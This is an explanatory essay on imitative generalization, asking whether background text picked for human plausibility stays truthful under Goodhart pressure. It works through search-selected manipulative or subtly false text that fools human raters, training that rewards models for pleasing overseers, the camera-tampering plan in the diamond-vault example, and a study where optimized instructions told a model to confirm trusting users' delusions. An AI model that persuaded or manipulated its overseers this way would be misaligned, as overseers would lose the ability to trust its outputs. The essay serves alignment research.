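# Can background text chosen for its plausibility to humans be trusted? Goodhart's law in imitative generalization

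## How imitative generalization scores background text

Imitative generalization is a proposed method for getting honest answers from AI systems on questions that humans cannot check. A search program looks for background text, called z, that people find believable and that helps them predict recorded answers. People then assume z is true while answering new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the method in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Beth Barnes, 2021) presented a simplified version and gave the method its present name.

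### The problem

A model trained on a very large body of data can pick up regularities that none of its overseers have noticed. The overseers would like to learn what it has found by asking it questions. They can train it on questions whose answers they already know, but that training rewards the model equally for reporting what it has learned and for reporting what a human would say. These answers match on the training questions but differ on exactly the questions where the overseers need help. Barnes considers a drift towards human-like answers a natural way for this training to go wrong. Overseers who lack the model's information may also approve a plan that looks good to them but has serious consequences they could not foresee.

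Imitative generalization uses questions with recorded answers, called D, to help answer questions that matter but have no recorded answers, called D\*. For example, D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D\* might contain questions about the next few. The usual machine learning approach is to train a neural network on D and run it on D\*. Many rules fit D about equally well, and the network's architecture and training method determine which one it learns. People would immediately reject some of those rules for contradicting what everyone knows about objects and causes, so a person who could study all of D would probably generalize more sensibly. But D may contain billions of examples, too many for anyone to study, so the proposal tries to approximate what that person would conclude.

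### The objective

Christiano's objective is to choose the z that maximizes

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log f(y \mid x, z)$$

Here z is the background text. In the simplest version it is a few pages long and might contain rules for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. Prior(z) is the probability a human assigns to z being true before seeing the data, and its logarithm is the plausibility score. Each pair (x, y) in D is a question and its recorded answer. The function f models human predictions, so f(y | x, z) estimates the probability that a human who assumes z would assign to y as the answer to x. The sum over D is the data-fit term. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so a better text has a total closer to zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

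The formula is Bayes' rule with one piece left out. The full rule reads

$$\log P(z \mid D) = \log P(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, z) - \log P(D)$$

and the last term is the same for every z, so it cannot affect which text wins. The winner is the text that someone with the human's beliefs would consider most probable after seeing all of D. For the sum to be valid, the answers must be independent of each other once z is fixed. That assumption also makes the work feasible for people, who only ever have to consider one question at a time. (z can also express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for some quantity. Barnes notes that the plausibility score then becomes a measure of how far z departs from the human's prior, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has to enter as a penalty.)

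The model f learns from human predictions, never from the recorded answers. If it trained on the answers directly, it could store the regularities of D in its own weights, and z might contribute nothing to the predictions. Because f only imitates what a person would say after reading z, information about D can improve the total only if it is in z. A simpler scheme would have a model make predictions, attach an explanation to each, and lose reward when the explanation sounds suspicious. Under that scheme, the explanation need not reflect the computation that produced the prediction.

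### The procedure

Barnes describes the training roughly as follows.

1. People compare pairs of candidate texts and say which is more plausible. They also take a candidate z as given and judge how likely various answers to questions in D would be.
2. Two models learn from these judgments. One, the learned judge, predicts how plausible people would find a text. The other is f, the model of human predictions.
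3. A search program proposes many versions of z, adds the two models' scores for each, and moves towards higher totals.
4. As the search moves, its candidates stop resembling the texts that people judged at the start. People judge the newer candidates, and both models retrain on those judgments.
5. Once the search settles on a text, z\*, people read it and use it to answer a sample of the questions in D\*.
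6. A final model trains on those answers and handles the rest of D\*.

The method uses a learned judge and f because a search may need far more scores than people could supply by hand. Step 1 uses comparisons because hardly anyone can say whether a page of text has a log probability of −20 or −35. Comparing two texts is much easier, but it shows only which one a person finds more believable, not by how many nats. The objective needs that difference in nats because it trades plausibility against data fit on a common scale. Asking people for ratios ("how many times more likely is this text than that one?") would supply the missing scale if they could answer reliably.

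Steps 4 to 6 are meant to provide the safety benefit. Neural networks do fairly well when their test questions come from the same distribution as their training questions, and poorly or unpredictably otherwise. The final model trains on a sample of D\* and runs on the remainder of D\*, so people using z\*, rather than the model, generalize from known questions to target questions. The guarantee covers only average quality, so a model that fails on one question in a million could show no failures in the sample.

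### The husky example

Barnes illustrates the method with dog breeds. The people labelling photographs know what dogs are but don't know the breeds, and they have no guidebook. In the labelled photographs, D, every husky happens to stand on snow. In the unlabelled ones, D\*, some huskies stand on grass. The background text, z, could include either a description of a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or an instruction to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is mostly white pixels.

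Some invented numbers show how the objective chooses. Let D contain 100 photographs, and let a labeller who assumes either description give the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. The data-fit term is then 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5, for both. Let the learned judge score the wolf-like description at −20 and the white-pixel rule at −32. (Both numbers are low because any specific text is one among an enormous number of possible texts.)

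| Description in z | Plausibility score | Data-fit term | Total | Answer for a husky on grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −20 | −10.5 | −30.5 | Husky |
| Mostly white pixels below | −32 | −10.5 | −42.5 | Some other breed |

The two descriptions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends only on their plausibility. The difference is 12 nats, which means a person finds the wolf-like description about 160,000 times as probable as the other. People given that description label the huskies on grass correctly, and the final model learns to do the same.

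A small change to the numbers reverses the result. If the white-pixel rule led labellers to give the right answer a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9, perhaps because snow is easier to recognize than a breed, it would gain about 0.054 nats per photograph. That would cancel the 12-nat deficit after 222 photographs, and with 1,000 photographs the white-pixel rule would win by 42 nats, because the data-fit term grows with the size of D while the plausibility score stays fixed. Conversely, a few huskies on grass in D would count heavily against the white-pixel rule. So plausibility matters most where D provides little evidence, and D may provide very little about target questions that differ systematically from the known ones.

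The −20 in the table reflects human opinion, so it would still be −20 if huskies looked nothing like wolves but people believed they did.

Text may be a poor form for z. Barnes points out that writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long document, that long strings are hard to search over because they offer no gradient to follow, and that some knowledge (she mentions protein folding) may not go into words efficiently. Her alternative is a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dog ears. The husky problem remains, because a note that calls a snow detector a husky detector fits D perfectly well. The hope is that a person inspecting the network would find the note implausible after seeing that ears, tail and coat play no part in making the supposed husky detector fire. It is an open question whether people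 could inspect a large network closely enough to do this.

### Goodhart's law, amplification and debate

Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. For example, call length may be a reasonable sign of a call centre's efficiency, but if the centre starts rewarding short calls, operators may hang up on customers with difficult problems. In imitative generalization, the measure is the plausibility score and the goal is truth. People's sense of what is plausible may track truth quite well for the texts they ordinarily read. But the search compares a great many unusual texts and keeps the one with the highest score, which may have come top because it is true or because its score is mistakenly high.

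Amplification is a way to let people judge more than they could alone, by giving them AI assistants. The descriptions in the husky example fit on a line each, but a z that held everything a large model had learned might fill a library. To answer a question such as "how likely is this answer if z is true?", the human breaks it into smaller questions, the assistants answer each one by finding the relevant passages in z, and the human combines the answers. A model then learns to imitate the whole team, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round. If all goes well, each round can handle harder questions than the one before.

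Debate addresses the same problem by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human, or a model trained to imitate one, picks the winner. To predict the answer to x, the debaters would argue about what follows if everything in z is true, and each would quote short passages from z in support. The judge could then decide without reading most of z. Amplification or debate would also have to supply the plausibility score, because people can't rate text they haven't read. This is somewhat harder than answering questions correctly, because the procedure must also reproduce a sensible prior.

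### Related systems

Barnes described imitative generalization as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and nobody appears to have since published an implementation in which people rate the plausibility of candidate texts and a search then optimizes those ratings. In June 2026, a reader commenting on a related project said it resembled imitative generalization and that they knew of no empirical work on the method. However, several groups have built systems that share parts of the method's objective and differ from it mostly in the prior.

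Almost the same formula appears in work on prompt optimization, the automatic search for instructions that make a language model perform a task well. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) scores a candidate instruction by its log prior plus the summed log probability of the correct outputs on a small set of examples. A language model replaces the human reader, and the prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the instruction as a string of words. This prior measures fluency, so a false instruction in good English need not score worse on it than a true one.

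Zhou and Ou started from instructions produced by an earlier method and raised average test accuracy over 24 tasks from 60.04% to 63.23%. On some tasks, accuracy fell while the score kept improving. This is Goodhart's law in a system with the same two-term objective, but Zhou and Ou attribute it to overfitting on very small example sets. The problem was therefore probably in the data-fit term, so the result is little evidence of whether a plausibility score would stay reliable under optimization.

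The effect of having no prior is clearer. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) searched for questions that would make a small language model produce a given answer. When they optimized only the probability of the answer, a greedy search found gibberish that made the answer more likely than the real questions did. They attribute this to the missing prior. Their preferred method samples from a distribution that combines fluency with fit, the probability of the answer. It produced the most fluent questions of the methods they compared, with slightly worse fit. But a greedy search that started from random tokens still returned unreadable strings when the objective included fluency. Including a prior in the objective evidently does not guarantee that the search will find text the prior favours. Here too the prior measured fluency, so the experiment is evidence about whether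 z would be readable, not whether it would be believable.

Other systems search over hypotheses written in plain English. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) uses a prior that favours shorter or simpler hypotheses. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, keep a population of written hypotheses and revise them as data come in, with good results on regression, classification and rule-discovery tasks. They treat the language model as a black box, so they cannot compute a hypothesis's prior probability, and they drop the prior from the rule for accepting revisions. Plausibility enters only through what the language model tends to propose, so a strange hypothesis that fits the data is not penalised once it has been proposed.

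*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) comes closest to providing a human prior. It models how people learn concepts from a few examples. A language model proposes concepts in English, such as "powers of two", and the system weighs each one by a prior and by its fit to the examples. Ellis fitted the prior to human behaviour. In the larger of his two main tests, which used existing data from 1,596 people learning 112 concepts about coloured shapes, the system accounted for 81% of the variance in people's responses. Fitting the prior was critical. The unadjusted language-model score depended heavily on a concept's wording, whereas the fitted prior could reflect its meaning. This is some evidence that fluency is a poor substitute for human plausibility.

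Ellis's method still differed from Christiano's proposal. Participants judged whether new items belonged to a concept, rather than rating the plausibility of written concepts, and Ellis inferred the prior that would best explain their judgments. Ellis also used computer code, rather than human readers, to work out what each concept implied about the examples. The system considered only about 100 proposals per batch of examples, which puts little pressure on the prior. When the correct concept was "the largest, and it also happens to be blue", people seem to have learned "largest blue" instead, and so did the system. Matching people's mistake is a good result for a model of human learning, but a problem for a method that relies on the human prior to pick out true text.

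*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026), the project that drew the comment in June 2026, uses no prior. It had a language model repeatedly rewrite another model's instructions to earn more reward, in settings where the reward was deliberately flawed. One setting rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. The highest-scoring instructions told the model, in readable English, to confirm the suspicions of users who follow advice blindly and debunk those of users who check. Biddulph and colleagues could then delete the offending lines, although in a few cases innocuous-looking remnants still produced some of the bad behaviour. It is encouraging that searched text can describe a trick this openly, but no part of the reward depended on how the instructions looked to a human reader, so there was no incentive to hide the trick. A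 plausibility score would add that incentive.

None of these experiments optimized text for direct human ratings of plausibility and then checked the resulting text against the facts. So it is still unknown what a search for high plausibility finds, which is the main question about Christiano's objective.

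## The case that the search selects persuasive falsehoods

The plausibility score of any text is the score it deserves plus whatever the judge has got wrong:

$$S(z) = W(z) + E(z)$$

S(z) is the plausibility score. W(z) is the warranted plausibility, meaning the log probability that a reader who weighed all their background knowledge correctly would give to z before seeing the data. E(z) is the judging error, which is positive when the judge overrates the text. (Warrant is not the same as truth. Some true claims look unlikely until the data come in.)

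The search keeps the text with the highest S, the sum of warrant (W) and error (E), so a nat of error counts for as much as a nat of warrant. How much harm this does depends on what the errors are like.

### Two worked cases

Both cases use invented numbers and give scores in points above the average candidate, so a score can be positive even though log probabilities are negative.

(a) Suppose a text's score is the sum of W, its warrant, and E, the appeal that its warrant doesn't account for. Let W and E be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the score has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 texts scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. W and E vary equally, so on average each supplies half of that score. The winner therefore looks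 twice as good as it is, but its warrant is still 2.3 points above the average candidate's. Comparing more texts raises the winner's warrant further. The best of a million scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is warrant.

(b) Now suppose that one text in 10,000 manipulates its reader into adding 10 points to its score but is otherwise ordinary. A search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including such a text, while a search of a million includes about 100 of them. The best of those 100 scores about 13.5, compared with 6.9 for the best of the rest, so the larger search almost always selects a manipulative text.

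| Candidates compared | Chance that at least one is manipulative | Warrant of the winner in (a) | Average warrant of the winner in (b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 3.4 | 1.8 |

In (b), a stronger search helps at first and then does harm. The partial recovery at a million candidates occurs because the search now has 100 manipulative texts to choose from and picks one of the better ones. This assumes that manipulative texts are otherwise as good as the rest, which seems generous. If they were on average 5 points less warranted, the best of the 100 would score about 8.5. It would still usually win, but would be about 3 points less plausible than a candidate picked at random.

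A trial run with 100 candidates would contain no manipulative text 99 times in 100. How strong the search can get before it starts to do harm depends on how common manipulative text is and how many points it gains, and nobody knows either number. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate such a point in advance without a mathematical description of the error.

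### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the effect in (a) regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. They consider this unavoidable, since every inexact measure has such a gap, but it is also mild. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that when nothing else is going wrong, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, although its expected value is lower than its score suggests.

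*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the remedy as "just use Bayes", which in (a) means halving every plausibility score. Halving doesn't change the ranking by plausibility, but it does change how much plausibility counts relative to data fit in imitative generalization, which adds the two. In (a), a 12-nat advantage in the score should count as about 6 nats, so an objective that counts all 12 gives human opinion twice the weight it should.

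Case (b) is harder to classify. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals breaks the relation. A search that finds manipulative text by chance has no goals, so it fits the extremal description better. It becomes adversarial if the search program models its readers and proposes texts for their effect on those readers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton use "adversarial" in this sense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They thought their own models were too weak for such strategies and warned that the trends they had measured might break down once models became capable of them. The boundary between the two categories is blurry. Manheim said in the discussion under *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that he and Garrabrant had left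 the adversarial category less clear than the others.

A blind search finds manipulative text at its natural rate, one in 10,000 in the example. A program that learns from scores finds it more often, because once one such text has gained 10 points, the program proposes more like it. A program that could predict readers' reactions might not need 10,000 attempts, so the number of candidates it tried would understate how strong its search was.

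### When the errors have heavy tails

Case (a) stays mild because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one is very large and the other is ordinary.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what this does to selection. Let V be the true value of an option and X the error in its score, and keep only the options for which X + V reaches a threshold t. The theorem has three conditions:

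- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed.
- The chance that V exceeds t shrinks faster than the chance that X does, by more than a factor of t.

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the threshold rises, the options that pass it become no better on average than options picked at random. For background text, this means the search could keep raising the score and still end with a text with only average warrant. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in this theorem the selected options are no worse than average either.

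They also proved a converse. If the error is independent of the value and has a light enough tail, and the value has no upper limit, then the average value of the selected options grows without limit as the search gets stronger. Case (b) meets these conditions, because a fixed bonus of 10 points does not make a tail heavy, which is why its last column eventually recovers. But the winner's warrant needs about ten million candidates to get back to 2.3, which (a) reaches with 1,000. The theorem is therefore little comfort at the search strengths people would actually use.

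El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it can turn negative, so that higher scores among the top options go with worse results. By their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even if the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A search that keeps one text in a million is far more selective than one that keeps the top 1%.

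Most of these results need the error to be independent of the value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample without independence, in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose V lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre options, because the error has a wider spread than V and is more likely to reach a high threshold. (They give the limiting value of V as 0. It seems to be 1, the top of the error-prone band, but in either case V stops improving.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse example, in which the error has its thickest tail for the worst options and selection drives the value down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without the independence assumption.

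Independence is a particularly poor assumption for plausibility scores, because no log probability can exceed zero. A judge can overrate a text that warrants −2 by at most 2 nats, but one that warrants −200 by up to 200, so the least plausible texts can be overrated the most. The ceiling also rules out the unlimited scores in the theorems.

A common safeguard penalizes a system for drifting from typical output, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, whether or not the errors are independent of the value. A system can produce typical text nearly all the time and an extreme text very rarely. For example, suppose a typical output has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A system that instead produces a text scoring above 1,000 once in every 1,000 outputs raises its average score by more than 1 point, while adding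 only about 0.013 nats of divergence. This strategy works for a system that produces many outputs. Imitative generalization picks a single text, so the theorem about thresholds is more relevant to it.

The little evidence available suggests that real judges' errors are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which predict human ratings of responses much as the learned judge predicts ratings of plausibility. For one of them, the scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, and a direct search for high-scoring strings found only small gains. But if one text in 10,000 were manipulative, a sample of 16,000 would contain one or two, too few to show up in a plot. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in real reward models depend on the value, in which case light tails would not guarantee that the search avoids persuasive falsehoods.

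### What the winning text might be like

The procedure has two sources of judging error, since the learned judge imitates people imperfectly and people judge imperfectly:

$$E(z) = \big[S_{\text{learned}}(z) - S_{\text{human}}(z)\big] + \big[S_{\text{human}}(z) - W(z)\big]$$

A search can exploit either bracket, and the remedies differ.

A text that exploits only the first bracket would not fool a human. It might be a strange run of words that the learned judge happens to score highly but any reader would dismiss. Image classifiers have a similar weakness to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make the classifier give a wrong answer. In the comments on Christiano's original post, a reader asked whether an image classifier produced by his method would still be vulnerable to them, and Christiano said yes. The final model is only a distillation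 of the overseers' judgments, as ordinary image classifiers are, so it is vulnerable for the same reason.

Christiano was talking about the final model, but the learned judge and f, the model of human predictions, also imitate human judgments and should share the weakness. They are also more exposed to it, because a search for the highest score is also a search for inputs that the learned judge overrates, while the final model receives an adversarial example only by bad luck or when somebody supplies one.

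Retraining on fresh human ratings works well against such text. People rate the strange string very low, and retraining corrects the learned judge's score. The search may then find another string, and nobody knows how many rounds it would take to run out of them, but people rate these texts correctly, so every round moves the judge's scores in the right direction.

Retraining the learned judge on new human ratings cannot remove overly persuasive text, because the raters agree with the judge. For example, a text might explain every recession of the last century by one vivid cause. If readers find it more convincing than its evidence warrants, their ratings will confirm its inflated score. More ratings make the judge match its raters more closely, including their mistakes, so it gets better at predicting what convinces them.

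Manipulative text persuades readers by means other than reasons. It might imply that only ignorant people doubt its claims, or include so much confident detail that readers give up checking. Retraining helps to the extent that new readers resist the effect or old readers recover from it. A large and varied group of raters would therefore catch some manipulative text, but text that worked on nearly everyone would survive.

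Subtly false text can score well without impressing anyone, as long as most readers miss the error. Suppose 40 pages of sound economics include one false claim, which is that a familiar relation between interest rates and investment reverses when rates go above 12%. The claim deserves a penalty of 5 nats, but only one reader in 20 notices the problem. The average penalty is then 0.25 nats, so the text scores 4.75 nats too high. More ratings from similar readers would only give a more precise estimate of the same 0.25. Readers who knew the subject would correct the score, but the method is meant for subjects where such readers may not exist.

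### Human errors have a direction

Averaging over many readers cancels random mistakes, but some of people's mistakes are systematic and would remain alongside the learned judge's errors. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) demonstrated an important one, the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a claim more probable when a detail is added to it. The detailed version can never be more probable, because it is true only when the plain version is also true.

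In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. In one version, 142 students judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

Another experiment is closer to imitative generalization because it involved forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47%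 for the invasion and suspension together.

The log of a geometric mean of probabilities is the average of their logs, so the result converts directly into a plausibility score. The story about Poland gained ln(0.47/0.14), or about 1.2 nats, from a detail that should have lowered its score. Ten details with the same effect would add 12 nats, which equals the gap between the wolf-like description of a husky and the white-pixel rule. Nobody seems to have tested whether such gains add up over a long text, and presumably they shrink at some point. Still, a search program that keeps whatever additions raise a text's score would tend to collect such details.

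Better questions can reduce the bias. No forecaster saw both versions, but Barnes's procedure has people compare texts side by side, which might help them notice that one version contains the other. The students did compare the two statements about Linda directly, though, and most still got it wrong. Wording can make a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25% did when the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group.

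Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in the comments on Barnes's post that people are very bad at assigning priors even to relatively simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. He also said he had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to many large claims taken together.

Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at this. Her main reply was that we can't get a better prior than the best one a human with AI assistants can produce, and that if such a human trusted a neural network's prior more than their own, they could adopt it. She also thought that science is mostly about collecting data rather than improving priors, and that people need only say whether a change to the text makes it more or less plausible.

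The reply is a reasonable defence of the human prior against its competitors, but it doesn't address what a search does to that prior. Someone who forms opinions with a mediocre prior will make moderate mistakes, while a search through a million texts can find the ones on which the same prior is most wrong. Asking people about small changes doesn't obviously help either, because adding a vivid detail is a small change, and Tversky and Kahneman's subjects wrongly judged that it made a claim more probable.

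### What Christiano and his colleagues have said

Christiano described the general danger a month before he proposed the method, in a discussion of facts that an AI system may have learned but that its overseers cannot check. His examples included the difference between whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. He worried mainly that training may reward a model as much for pleasing its overseers as for reporting what it has learned. The pleasing answer could even earn more reward wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to people.

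He then offered imitative generalization as a possible solution. He set human error aside, suggesting that researchers studying the machine learning difficulties could treat the human as a source of reasonable priors, though they would need to relax this assumption later.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a search with much the same structure. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good. Choosing a plan by its predicted video is like choosing background text by its plausibility.

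They also consider training a model on people's answers to questions about what really happened in a video. If some of those answers are wrong, training favours a model that predicts what a person watching the video would believe over one that reports the information it has about what happened.

They object to imitative generalization itself for a different reason, however. They assume for the sake of argument that the method's other difficulties can be overcome and that the search finds the changes to people's picture of the world that allow the best predictions. They worry that the new picture may contain no familiar concepts such as "diamond" or "robber", so that people who adopted it could predict the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. The worry that the search will find persuasive falsehoods follows from what they say about plans and cameras, but they do not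 make that objection to the method.

### What the argument needs

The search can select a persuasive falsehood only if human judges greatly overrate its plausibility, it can find the falsehood, and the data does not penalize that falsehood.

"Large" here means large relative to the other differences between candidates. If the manipulative texts in (b) gained 2 points instead of 10, the best of 100 would score about 5.5 and would rarely beat the best ordinary text in a million, which scores 6.9. The forecasting experiment did measure 1.2 nats, but that is modest and concerns one sentence. There is no comparable figure for a long text that a search has optimized, so the 10 points in (b) are an assumption.

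The second condition is stricter than it looks, because the search follows the learned judge and not people directly. Suppose a text would manipulate almost any reader in a way nobody has seen before. The learned judge has no examples of that effect, so there is no particular reason for it to score the text higher, or for the search to move towards it, until people happen to rate something similar. By contrast, ordinary persuasive devices such as vivid causes, coherent stories and a confident tone run through the texts that people rate from the beginning, so the learned judge can pick up their effect on ratings early. The search is therefore more likely to produce persuasive text than exotic manipulation, at least until the search program can model readers itself.

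Whether the third condition holds depends on what the falsehood is about. If the economics text were also wrong about the effect of ordinary interest rates, people who relied on it would predict the recorded answers badly, and the data-fit term would lower the text's score. The false claim about rates above 12% does not lower the score if rates never went above 12% in D.

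## The case that the data and a limited search keep the text truthful

Imitative generalization requires the background text z to help people predict the recorded answers in D, however convincing the text sounds. Barnes and Christiano rely mainly on this requirement to keep falsehoods out of z. A weaker search might add protection by stopping before it reaches the texts that fool people most.

### What the recorded answers can catch

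In the comments on Barnes's post, Ngo asked how imitative generalization differs from rewarding a model for correct predictions and penalizing it for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that z gets credit only for the predictions people make from it. A model trained the way Ngo described could attach a reassuring but empty explanation to a good prediction, but an empty z would earn little credit because it wouldn't help people predict.

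Another commenter worried that f, the model of human predictions, might learn facts about D on its own and "play dead" when paired with a random z so that nobody would notice. Christiano answered that f only imitates people, so it gains nothing from such facts. He also expected z to stay readable, because its only use is to help a human make predictions. Biddulph and colleagues use the term "legible learning" in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* for methods like this, which store what they learn in a form people can read.

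We can calculate whether a falsehood that worsens people's predictions lowers a text's score enough to rule the text out. Suppose z could contain either a false claim or a true alternative, people find the false one more plausible by 5 nats, and D contains 10,000 questions.

| Where the false claim worsens predictions | Cost in data fit | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On all 10,000 known questions, by 0.001 nats each | 10 nats | The false claim loses by 5 |
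| On 10 known questions, by 0.4 nats each | 4 nats | The false claim wins by 1 |
| Only on target questions | 0 | The false claim wins by 5 |

The first row is impressive because nobody would notice a loss of 0.001 nats on a single question. It means that people give the right answer a probability of 0.8991 instead of 0.9. A large D also helps with rare errors. If a false claim loses 0.4 nats on one question in a million, 10,000 questions will probably include no such case, but a billion will include about 1,000, for a total loss of about 400 nats.

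More data of the same kind doesn't help with the last row. Suppose D covers the first four years after a vaccine came into use, and D\* covers the next ten. Protection fades after six years, but readers find it more plausible that it lasts for life. Both claims imply the same predictions for the first four years, so they fit D equally well. People using the false claim would do well on every known question, so the overseers would have no warning that the answers would go wrong from the seventh year on.

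A judge whose ratings obeyed the laws of probability would give some protection even here. Adding a claim to a text can't make the whole text more probable, so a claim that never improves predictions on D usually makes the text somewhat less plausible. The search should delete it, or weaken it to "protection lasts at least four years", which fits D just as well and is true whenever the stronger claim is. Christiano made a related argument that, even when z is too long for anyone to read in full, the model that assesses plausibility has an incentive to look up a passage that matters only for target questions, to show that z is needlessly complex.

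Real judges don't reliably follow this rule. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often rate the more specific story as more likely, and when judges do this, keeping "for life" can improve the text's score in the search. Even if judges avoid that mistake, a reader who learns only that protection lasts at least four years must still guess about the eighth year.

The wrong answer may not count as a failure by the method's own standard. The appendix to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* compares the method to a Bayesian reasoner updating on all of D, and such a reasoner keeps their prior beliefs where D is uninformative. This fits Barnes's reply to Ngo that no better prior is available than that of a human with AI assistants. An ordinary network trained on D also has no data about the eighth year.

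This seems right for a single claim. But z may contain hundreds of claims that D has no bearing on, and for each one the search favours the version with the highest rating. That rating is the sum of the claim's warrant and the judge's error. A person forming their own view on each question would make mistakes in various directions, whereas the search favours mistakes that people find convincing, so the overseers are also less likely to notice them.

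### Text that fits the data too easily

Ngo raised another problem. As far as he could see, only the human prior stops z from consisting mainly of object-level knowledge (particular facts about the world) instead of general rules. In the extreme case, z would just list the answers to the questions in D.

Listing the recorded answers in z gains nothing if the judge is perfect. Suppose a person has no idea whether the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Adding "the answer is yes" to z raises the probability they give to the recorded answer from 0.5 to 1, which raises its log-probability by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. But the added statement had a prior probability of 0.5, so it lowers the plausibility score by the same amount, cancelling the gain exactly. A general rule that gets many answers right lowers plausibility only once, by a modest amount, so it will score higher overall than the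 list.

But a small error in the penalty can break this cancellation. Somebody who skims a table of 10,000 answers might find it reasonable and subtract only 0.5 nats per entry instead of 0.69. The table would then gain about 1,900 nats, more than enough to beat a good general rule that fits the data slightly worse.

Barnes gave a more realistic case in an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast. The hypothesis "copy the output of this big neural net" would get all the answers on D right, but people who follow it on D\* would be trusting the network's way of generalizing, which the method was meant to avoid. Barnes concluded that the human prior has to count heavily against this hypothesis.

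The search may have to weight plausibility very heavily relative to fit with the data. Suppose people copying the network give each recorded answer a probability of 0.99, while people using a readable text give it 0.90. Copying the network then scores better by about 0.095 nats per question, or 953 nats over 10,000 questions. Someone who thought the network had only a one-in-a-million chance of being trustworthy would subtract just 14 nats for implausibility.

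A strict Bayesian would subtract much more, because before seeing D nobody had any reason to pick those particular weights from all the possible settings. If the network has a million weights and each takes two bits to specify, the penalty is about 1.4 million nats. That would far outweigh the network's advantage on 10,000 questions, but on a billion questions the advantage would be 95 million nats. And people asked whether a network seems reliable would hardly think to subtract anything for its weights.

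A network in z also weakens the check that D provides on everything else in z. Suppose z contains the instruction "copy this network" and a false account of how the network reaches its answers. People who copy the network's output will predict D just as well whether or not they believe the account, but the account will mislead them if they later use it to answer other questions. A table of answers has the same effect, because people who can look up the answers don't need the general claims in the rest of z to predict D.

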